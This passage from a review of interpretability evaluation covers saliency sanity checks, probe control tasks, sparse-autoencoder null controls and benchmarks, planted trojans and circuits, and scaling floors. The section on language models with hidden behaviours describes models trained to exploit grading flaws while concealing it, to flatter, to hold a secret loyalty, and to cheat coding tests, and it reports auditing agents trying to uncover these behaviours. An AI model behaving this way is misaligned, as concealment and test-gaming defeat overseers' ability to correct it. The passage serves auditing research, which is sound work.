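Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight test because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. Their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. This fits the proof in the previous section that guided backpropagation partly copies the image. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that uses no trained network.

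The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the attributions when they compared the maps. When they ignored the signs, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had scrambled several blocks. When they kept the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they had scrambled the top layers. The method multiplies a gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, with a black baseline, every background pixel therefore gets an attribution of zero, and the digit's shape appears even if the gradient is pure noise. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also traced the similarity of such maps to this multiplication, and added that conclusions from images do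 not carry over directly to text.

### Was there really nothing to find?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task had distorted these results. A correct map for a digit classifier highlights the digit, since there is nothing else in the picture. But a random network may also respond mainly to the digit, so a correct map of that network would highlight it too. The two maps would look alike because both are correct. The same could happen with photographs that show a single centred object.

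They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should attend to only part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99 per cent accuracy. In another, they put two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks because, like plain gradients, it highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for the random network.

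This is good evidence against the claim that guided backpropagation never reflects the network. The evidence is limited because Yona and Greenfeld compared example maps by eye, although they did know which object the maps should highlight. It is also consistent with the finding that guided backpropagation ignores the later layers. The networks for shapes and digits were trained separately, so their early layers could differ, and a method that reflects only early layers could still produce different maps. The method would remain unsuitable for explaining why the later layers chose one class over another.

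Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two tests. In an occlusion test, they blurred the regions that a map scored highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units that contributed, did substantially better on this test than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. But guided backpropagation does worse than those two when researchers scramble the network's weights.

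Part of the conflict comes from the similarity score, called SSIM. For two patches A and B with the same average brightness, it is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. A low score after scrambling counts as good. Two patches of unrelated random noise have a covariance near zero, so they get almost the best possible score. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise every time would therefore excel. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which could explain some of their advantage.

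The other part comes from the scrambling, which leaves some of what the network has learned intact. If the lower layers do not respond to grass, no random layer above them can respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after scrambling. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose one group of units has activations ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, and random weights connect both to a neuron above. Binder and colleagues proved that when the stronger group contributes positively, the weaker group's contribution matches or exceeds it at most about 3 per cent of the time. In ResNet-34, connections that skip past a layer preserved so much that the outputs for the 1,000 classes stayed clearly correlated with their original values after the researchers randomised a late layer. In that case, a faithful map should change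 only a little.

Binder and colleagues concluded that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. They also acknowledged that occlusion is an imperfect alternative, because blurring produces images unlike those the network was trained on.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the input, which removes much of the noise before the comparison. The other avoids similarity scores and measures how much more disordered the map becomes when the whole network is random:

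q = (H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

H is the entropy of the map's values, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly over their range. If H rises from 4 to 5, q is 0.25. On this version of the test, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients, the reverse of the original result. A map of random numbers scored lower than it had on the original test, as it should, but in some settings Grad-CAM still ranked slightly below it.

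When Hedström and colleagues randomised the network, the output of every method they tested changed, so all of them passed if any change counts. Adebayo and colleagues had reported no change for guided backpropagation, so whether a method passes depends on the measure as well as on how much change is required. The repaired tests were usually more reliable than the original, but all three versions scored between about 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

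Researchers still sometimes conclude too much from a passed control. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but random noise would also give low similarity.

### Probes on untrained networks and random labels

A probe can score well because the network has organised its activations usefully, or because the probe has learned the task by itself. Zhang and Bowman (2018) separated these two explanations in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* by probing untrained networks. They used LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word, and trained small classifiers to predict grammatical labels from the activations. One task used 45 part-of-speech tags, and the other used 1,327 finer "supertags", which describe how a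 word combines with its neighbours.

The table gives the percentage of correct labels from the first layer of each network and from a baseline that always chooses a word's most frequent tag.

| Source of the prediction | Part of speech, all probe data | Part of speech, 1% of data | Supertags, all probe data | Supertags, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag for the word | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
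| Untrained network | 93.7 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 60.9 |
| Trained language model | 96.7 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the untrained network came within 3 points of the trained one on parts of speech and within 8 on supertags. Its score of 93.7, seen alone, might have led someone to conclude that it had learned grammar. With 1 per cent of the data, the untrained network fell below the simple baseline, while the trained network lost only 2 points on parts of speech.

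Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifiers were memorising. An untrained LSTM still mixes each word with its neighbours in a fixed, random way, so its activations carry information about nearby words. A classifier with enough examples can memorise which tags go with which combinations of words. To check, they trained classifiers to name a neighbouring word from an activation, and these did better on activations from the untrained networks than on those from any trained one. The poor result on the null control could therefore be fixed by giving the classifiers less training data, which made the gap between trained and untrained networks large.

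Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and randomised the labels instead. In their control task, a computer draws a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, and every occurrence of the word gets that tag. If "run" draws "adjective", it counts as an adjective in both "they run" and "a long run". The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the tag for each word. They defined

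selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For example, Hewitt and Liang tested a linear probe on ELMo, an early language model. It was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% accurate on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe was just 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but far better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

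Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With the linear probe, ELMo's second layer had a selectivity of 31.4, against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for an untrained version. Its accuracy was 96.6 per cent, slightly below the first layer's 97.2 and barely above the untrained version's 96.3, so accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had gained almost nothing from training. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, and that probes use this.

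Shrinking the larger probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, so this weakness was largely fixable too. But choosing the most selective probe can lower accuracy more on other tasks. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe reached 89.0 per cent accuracy and a larger one reached 93.9, so some of the information may be in a form that a simple probe cannot extract.

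*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task itself. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the best model for the control is a pure memoriser and the control is a poor match for the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses a learned prompt. It scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the study, but another of the study's experiments suggested the opposite. One likely problem is that an activation usually identifies its word, and the control label depends only on the word. The activation then contains the information needed for the control task, so success need not come from the probe alone.

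An alternative is to count how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that must memorise a lot needs more bits. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) found that this measure was stable across ten probe settings while accuracy was not, so the probe does not need to be tuned for selectivity. Control tasks are still used, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

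### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the random-network control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. The explanations of the SAE latents may still be true, because a random transformer passes on information about the words in its input, much as Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs did. A latent could therefore respond consistently to a particular word without reflecting anything the network had learned.

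Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and stopped parts of the SAE from learning. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens. In one control, they froze each latent's direction at its random starting value but trained the encoder, which determines when the latent activates. In another, they froze the encoder's weights but trained the directions and activation thresholds. In a third, "soft-frozen" control, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

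The main comparison looks bad for SAEs because the controls scored about as well as fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. In the automatic interpretability test, one language model describes a latent from examples, and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best separates, say, French text from other text. Causal editing changes latents to alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering other facts about Paris.

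Most of these close matches come from soft-frozen SAEs, which can still learn a good deal. A latent that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can reach 0.6 with a feature direction perpendicular to that starting direction. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE is therefore a weak null control. Korznikov and colleagues included it because they suspect that ordinary SAEs also stay near their starting directions and improve through small adjustments.

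The fully frozen controls show larger gaps on some measures.

| Measure | Fully trained | Directions frozen | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Reconstruction and causal editing scores differ between learned and random parts. Sparse probing scores barely differ when the directions are frozen, but this is not a fair null control because the score depends only on when latents are active, which the encoder could still learn. Freezing the encoder is a better control, and it still scored 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores partly to the size of the dictionary, because a few of its tens of thousands of latents will match almost any concept by chance. The frozen encoder did much worse on interpretability,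 with only about 30 per cent of its latents scoring above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs. That seems right, because if random directions do as well as learned ones on a test, a good score cannot show that the learned directions are correct, though they might still be correct.

### Testing the benchmarks

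If the measures are at fault, researchers need to test them separately. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, did so for six measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. The simplest check was to score the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so any change in the score was noise. For sparse probing with one latent, scores from two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 to be reliably different. The gap of 0.03 between Korznikov and colleagues' trained and control SAEs is below this threshold. For automatic interpretability the threshold was 0.016, so the gap between the two SAEs' scores of 0.90 and 0.87 is probably real, though small. These thresholds come from a different SAE, so the comparison is only approximate.

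Chanin also tracked SAEs during training and found that scores on two of the measures often got worse, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most important for one concept and checks whether this damages detection of that concept more than detection of related ones. Spurious correlation removal trains a probe on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the latents linked to gender.

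Chanin tested whether the measures track SAE quality by using artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed they would learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. The rarer features served as a null control, since a score about features the SAE has not learned should not depend on how good the SAE is. Sparse probing mostly behaved as it should. With one latent, its correlation with the SAE's true quality was 0.70 for single frequent features and 0.01 for single rare ones. When targeted probe perturbation removed 100 latents, its correlation was higher for rare features (0.75) than for frequent ones (0.46), the opposite of what it should be.

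Chanin added a positive control, an ideal SAE with exactly the correct directions and activations, which a good measure has to score highly. On spurious correlation removal at its standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the ideal one. Scores on such a measure are therefore no reason to drop SAEs or to keep them.

The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Even this version did poorly at distinguishing SAEs of similar design. Developers usually improve SAEs in small steps, so measures that cannot detect small improvements could lead them to drop a method that is getting better or keep working on one whose apparent gains are noise.

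### Controls for circuits

Circuits need null controls because the usual score, the share of a behaviour that a circuit preserves, has no fixed value that indicates failure. A simple control is to score many random circuits of the same size in the same way. Suppose a proposed circuit contains 5 per cent of a network's connections and preserves 87 per cent of the behaviour. If the best of 1,000 random circuits preserves 10 per cent, the choice of connections matters. If the proposed circuit instead contains 60 per cent of the connections and many random ones also preserve 87 per cent, the score is weak evidence of where the behaviour is located. The comparison is valid only if the proposed and random circuits are tested with the same ablation method, since Miller and colleagues found that the choice of method alone can change the score substantially.

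Random circuits are a weak control because the search algorithm has already compared many candidates and kept the best. A stricter control runs the whole search on an untrained network. The usual score, the percentage of the full network's preference for the right answer that the circuit recovers, does not work there. That preference is close to zero without training, so dividing by it can turn tiny differences into enormous scores. The researcher can instead measure how closely the circuit's outputs match those of the full network, which is possible for any network. If the search finds equally small and accurate circuits in untrained networks, finding one in a trained network is not evidence of a learned mechanism.

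### From a failed control to a decision

Even noise can pass a null control, so it makes sense to treat a pass only as a condition for going further. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which describes a method for reading what a model's neurons respond to, uses null controls this way. The method runs nine checks on each new model, two of which are null controls. If either null control fails, the researcher should not interpret the results. The other seven checks cannot rule out using the method. They measure how much a reading depends on things like the number and length of the prompts, and so limit what the researcher may conclude from it.

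Researchers should investigate a failure before dropping the method. A useful first step is a positive control like Chanin's, which checks that the measure can identify a correct answer. If it can't, its negative results are not evidence against the method. If the measure passes, the researcher can change one suspected cause of the failure and repeat the null control. Zhang and Bowman did this by cutting the probe's training data, and Hewitt and Liang by shrinking the probe. In both cases the gap between the real material and the control widened, which we would expect if the fault were fixable but not if the method's premise were false.

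The evidence against guided backpropagation is stronger than the evidence against sparse autoencoders, because a proof traces its failure to the backward rule, which changing the similarity score does not alter. There is no comparable proof against sparse autoencoders, and their null controls have so far been clearer evidence of weak measures than of a false premise. A new design that beat the fully frozen versions by a wide margin, on a measure that had passed its own controls, would favour further repair. If one design after another failed to do so on such a measure, a false premise would become the more likely explanation.

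## Tests in which the answer is known

Chanin used artificial features and therefore knew the correct dictionary, which made it possible to compare trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with an ideal one. Researchers can test any interpretability method this way by building a dataset or a network that contains an answer they chose, such as a list of features, a fault or a circuit, and checking whether the method finds it.

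An SAE trained on an ordinary language model may lack a latent for harmful intent because the model has no such feature. If a researcher planted the feature, an SAE without that latent has missed something that is there. The researcher can also change the optimiser, the amount of data or the design and test each version against the same known answer. If any version finds the answer, the approach can work in that setting, and the other versions' failures are fixable. If every version fails, however much data and training it gets, the approach is probably wrong for that setting.

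### Planted features for sparse autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. They gave each feature a random direction. Each activation was the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by a random strength, typically near 1. About 20 features were active at a time. In one version, every feature had a 1 in 160 chance of being active. In the other, the chances ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000, because real SAE latents differ greatly in how often they are active.

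They trained four SAE designs on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. These are the correct values, which nobody knows for a real network. TopK keeps exactly 20 latents for every activation, and BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activations on its own. For each planted feature, they then looked for the latent with the most similar direction.

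| SAE design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When the features were equally frequent, only 3 of the 3,200 had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The three failing designs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance, so the problem was hard to detect from their reconstruction. Twenty directions chosen from 3,200 can approximate most points in a 100-dimensional space even if none of them is correct.

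TopK's success shows that the dictionary can be recovered from these activations without labels. The other designs share its core idea, so their failure on this data is fixable. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves the optimiser fewer alternative solutions. This is plausible, although the limit does not match the data exactly, because the number of active features varies, usually between about 15 and 25.

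The failure with unequal frequencies is harder to fix, because none of the four designs solved it. The SAEs found almost only the most frequent features. With frequencies spread this widely, the rarest half of the features account for less than 1 per cent of all feature activity, so an SAE that misses all of them loses very little reconstruction accuracy. More data would provide more examples of each rare feature but would not change its small share of the reconstruction error.

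A researcher could find out which matters more by keeping the same 3,200 features and training on ten times as much data. If the SAEs kept recovering more of the rare features, the problem would be scale. If recovery levelled off, the training objective would be the likelier cause, and the next step would be to change it. The distinction matters for safety work, which often concerns rare behaviour.

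In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted a more realistic set of features, which Chanin later used to test the SAE benchmarks. The features lie in 768 dimensions and have unequal frequencies, and some tend to occur together. Most belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can be active only when a more general one, such as "dog", is active. The SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, because SAEs for real language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

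Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for its closest planted feature and computed its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that are detected. The best design, Matryoshka, scored about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels scored 0.974, so the information was easy to read.

They conclude that the bottleneck is how SAEs are designed and trained, not the premise that features are linear directions. This is right for their data, which were constructed to make the premise true, but the premise could still be false of real networks. Since SAEs fall short even when the premise holds, a similar shortfall on a real network is weak evidence that the premise is false.

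Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment also included Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. This encoder is more powerful than the usual single-step one, whose limits O'Neill and colleagues proved. When the features were packed into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved while its latents matched the planted features less well. On a real network, the better reconstruction would have been misleading, because the true features are unknown and the worse match could not have been measured.

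Which design performs best depends on the features researchers plant. Matryoshka led in *SynthSAEBench* but failed in Korznikov and colleagues' test with equally frequent features. The tests also differ in how crowded the features are. In *SynthSAEBench*, a feature's nearest neighbour has an average cosine similarity of about 0.15, while a rough calculation gives 0.35 for Korznikov and colleagues' 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Their setup is therefore already the harder one in this respect, though they argue that a more realistic setup would only be harder, because theirs leaves out correlations between features.

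### Planted faults in image classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several faults in image classifiers and tested 15 attribution methods on the faulty classifiers. For one fault, they placed every bird in the training images against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then distinguished empty skies from empty forests with 97 per cent accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background as a shortcut.

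The attribution maps highlighted the backgrounds. Their similarity to a reference map was between 0.78 and 0.98, where 1 means identical. But the researchers weighted that reference by each method's own map of the background without the animal. The scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.70 when the maps were compared with a plain mask that gives all the importance to the background.

The methods did not help detect wrong labels. After the researchers flipped 10 per cent of the training labels, the map for a mislabelled image was much like the map from a network trained with the correct label (similarity 0.73 to 0.99). The 54 participants in a study rejected most of the faulty networks because of their wrong predictions and made little use of the maps. They were less sure about the network with the background shortcut.

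In that experiment, the researchers knew to look at the background. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the case where the user does not know what to look for. They trained networks on X-rays and photographs of dogs after adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. A network counted as relying on this cue if adding it to other images switched the answer to that class more than 85 per cent of the time. The figure was below 10 per cent for the normal networks used as a comparison.

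When an image contained the tag, the maps usually highlighted it for networks that relied on it, but they often did so for normal networks too. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's similarity to a map of the tag alone was 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that did not, so a bright tag in this map is no evidence that the network uses it. Integrated Gradients separated the two kinds of network better on X-rays of hands, with similarities of 0.67 and 0.46. All the attribution methods did poorly on the blurred background.

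If the user looks only at images without the tag, no map can highlight it, however accurate the gradient. Saliency maps of ordinary images are therefore the wrong way to discover an unknown cue of this kind. For the more modest goal of confirming a suspected cue, the main obstacle is false alarms.

Adebayo and colleagues found a similar limit for TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a network's answer is to a concept the user defines with examples. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them. When they tested only medical concepts, the results for the faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly.

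Two hundred people then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a network for use. Participants who had been warned about possible cues and used TCAV gave the faulty networks a median rating of 2. The medians for all other groups were 3 or 4.

Methods that synthesise images do not require the user to have the right image. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested nine of them on a classifier with 12 trojans, which are planted links between a trigger and a wrong answer. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin, and four were everyday objects, such as a fork.

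For each method, 100 people looked at its images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. No method helped people pick the right trigger more than half the time on average, and none generally succeeded with the style triggers. Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency methods on images that contained a trigger patch, and most had trouble beating a simple edge detector at locating the patch.

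Feature visualisation's failure was partly fixable. The method had no convincing success when the optimiser built the image from waves of different frequencies, but visualising the same output neuron was among the best methods when a small network generated the image instead. The trojans and the neuron stayed the same, so the difference came from how the method represented the image. Visualising neurons inside the network worked less well, probably because a trigger is represented by many neurons together, many of which also respond to irrelevant things.

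### Networks with a known circuit

Researchers can plant a circuit in a transformer by writing a short program and converting it into the model's weights with Tracr, a tool by Lindner and colleagues. But *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most weights and activations in Tracr's networks are zero and that none of the features are in superposition. A method tuned on such networks may therefore do badly on ordinary ones.

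Their alternative is to train a network to follow the known circuit. During training, they replace one component's activation with its activation on another input, and do the same to the corresponding step of the program. The network must then give the same output as the program. They also replace activations of components outside the circuit, which must leave the output unchanged. Without this second requirement, components outside the circuit still influenced the answer. The resulting collection has 86 small networks. They examined the weights of one example, which resemble those of an ordinarily trained network much more closely than Tracr's do.

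Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit-discovery methods on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's components. In an earlier comparison on circuits that people had found by hand, neither method was clearly better. Edge attribution patching, which saves time by estimating each connection's effect from a gradient, did poorly. Averaging gradients along a path between two inputs, as Integrated Gradients does, made it statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Both versions were tested on the same circuits, so the poor results came from the gradient estimate, not from scoring connections separately.

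*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, includes one network with a known circuit for completing a sentence with the right name. Wang and colleagues proposed this task in 2023 and found a GPT-2 circuit for it, which Miller and colleagues later tested. The first column of figures gives the probability that a method ranks a random connection in the true circuit above a random one outside it. The second column is for ordinary GPT-2, whose true circuit is unknown, and measures how far circuits of various sizes depart from the full model's behaviour, so lower values are better.

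| Method | Known circuit (0.5 is guessing) | GPT-2 (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Measuring each connection's effect exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate for each connection | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Averaged gradients for each connection | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Gradient estimate for each component | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Exact measurement had the best score on GPT-2 and the worst on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it measures connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing several together. The first column covers only one network, so this result is not enough to reject exact measurement, but it is a reason not to assume that a method with a good score on GPT-2 has found the true circuit.

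*MIB* also tests whether a method can locate a variable in a hypothesised algorithm, such as the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. In Gemma 2, swapping this variable had the predicted effect 76 per cent of the time for directions learned with supervision, 63 per cent for plain neurons and 54 per cent for SAE latents, averaged over layers. Nobody built the algorithm into the model, so the low SAE score may partly reflect a wrong hypothesis, although the other two methods were tested on the same hypothesis and did better.

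A fixed test also lets other teams try repairs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used *MIB*. Combining several circuit-discovery methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked well, and non-linear methods substantially improved the search for variables. These gains suggest that some of the earlier failures were fixable. The non-linear methods still need null controls, because a flexible method may learn to compute the variable rather than find it in the model, as Hewitt and Liang's larger probes did.

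### Language models with hidden behaviours

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in how it was graded and to conceal this objective. Four human teams who did not know the objective then tried to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Such tests are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer cannot take the test again, and four teams are too few to show which tool helped teams succeed.

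Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They trained each behaviour in two ways, on chats that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing, which gave 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

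With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. In this tool, a second model writes many varied openings, and the model under study continues them as raw text outside the chat format. When the agent had to write the openings itself, the same technique did no better than chat, and in two thirds of those runs the agent never used it. The technique was sound, but it failed because of how the agent used it.

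Tools that read or change activations did worse. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 per cent, because they often confessed to faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

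For a model trained to oppose AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat and in eight with an SAE, whose active latents concerned regulation and criticism of governments. Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that fitted only the tests. The SAE had active latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A better dictionary might not have helped in the second case, since the relevant evidence was already there.

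A more capable agent might use such evidence better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow. But in November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* reported that activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, still gave no clear gains to agents of this kind.

### Are planted answers easier to find?

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that trojans are unusually strong associations, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of it. The second group's results support this concern. Across all tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. With raw-text continuation, the rate on the easiest type was 86.6 per cent, probably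 because those models had learned their behaviour from documents and readily produced similar text. On the hardest type, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The 14 behaviours were the same throughout, so a tool's success depended in large part on how the researchers had planted them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises the same problem and adds that it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

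Planting a circuit can also make a test unfairly hard. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until they followed the circuit perfectly. The small gradients could explain why gradient-based methods did badly, and ordinary networks may not have this problem.

A planted cue that looks more natural can be harder for the network to learn. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) argues that a cue should look natural but also be easy enough to learn that researchers can verify the model uses it. In Casper and colleagues' tests, trojans that used patches and styles produced the wrong answer 82 to 100 per cent of the time, but those that used everyday objects did so only 31 to 43 per cent of the time. If a method misses the fork, that may be partly because the network relies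 on forks only weakly.

Researchers can check how closely artificial networks and features resemble real ones. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on their own networks, Tracr's networks and ordinarily trained networks, and found that their own behaved more like the ordinarily trained networks than Tracr's did. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial features reproduced several patterns known from real language models, including that Matryoshka learns good latents but reconstructs poorly. Such checks cannot reveal properties of real networks that nobody has thought to build into the artificial ones.

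If the planted answer is easier to find than a natural one, failing to find it is strong evidence against the version of the method tested, but success is only weak evidence that the method works on natural cases. This holds only if planting has not created its own obstacle, such as the tiny gradients. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which of them will most resemble the models that auditors will have to examine.

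## Whether failures shrink with more size and compute

Researchers don't know the correct explanation of an ordinary network's behaviour, but they can still test the common defence that a disappointing method needs more scale. If so, its error should keep falling as the method's size, training data or compute grows. To check this, researchers run the method at several sizes, plot the error and see whether it is approaching zero or levelling off above zero.

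### Telling a floor from a slow decline

Suppose two teams each quadruple the size of their method three times and measure these errors:

| Relative size | Error of method A | Error of method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| 64 | 0.225 | 0.169 |

After two sizes the methods look identical, and at the third they separate. Method A's error falls by 0.10, then 0.05, then 0.025, so it approaches 0.20 but never gets below it. Method B's error falls by a quarter each time and heads for zero. With n as the relative size, the two curves are approximately

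A: 0.20 + 0.20 · n^(−0.5)
B: 0.40 · n^(−0.21)

If a, b and c are the errors at three sizes that grow by a constant factor, the estimated floor of such a curve is

(ac − b²) / (a + c − 2b)

This gives 0.20 for A and 0 for B, but the estimate is sensitive to noise. If a lucky run had given A an error of 0.24 instead of 0.25 at the third size, A's estimated floor would have been 0.15. Researchers therefore need several runs at each size, and a fourth size to check that the curve has the assumed shape, because a formula with three adjustable numbers will fit almost any three falling errors.

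Even if a method's error has no floor, scaling can require impractical increases in size to fix it. Method B would need to be about 800 times its original size to reach an error of 0.10, and over 50 million times its original size to reach 0.01.

If error levels off above the goal as size grows, increasing size alone will not be enough. The cause may be a false premise, but it may also be the training text, the sparsity limit or the encoder, all of which researchers can change, so the leveling off does not show that the approach is wrong.

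### The floor for sparse autoencoders

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with up to 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. They measured reconstruction error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. For n latents, of which k are active at a time, the error followed the formula

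L(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

where B(k) is the floor. With 32 active latents, their coefficients give an error of 0.42 for 131,000 latents. Extrapolating gives 0.30 for 16 million and 0.25 for a billion, against a floor of 0.20. Allowing 512 active latents lowers the floor to about 0.16, but simple explanations then fit the latents less well. As k approaches the number of dimensions, reconstruction becomes trivial.

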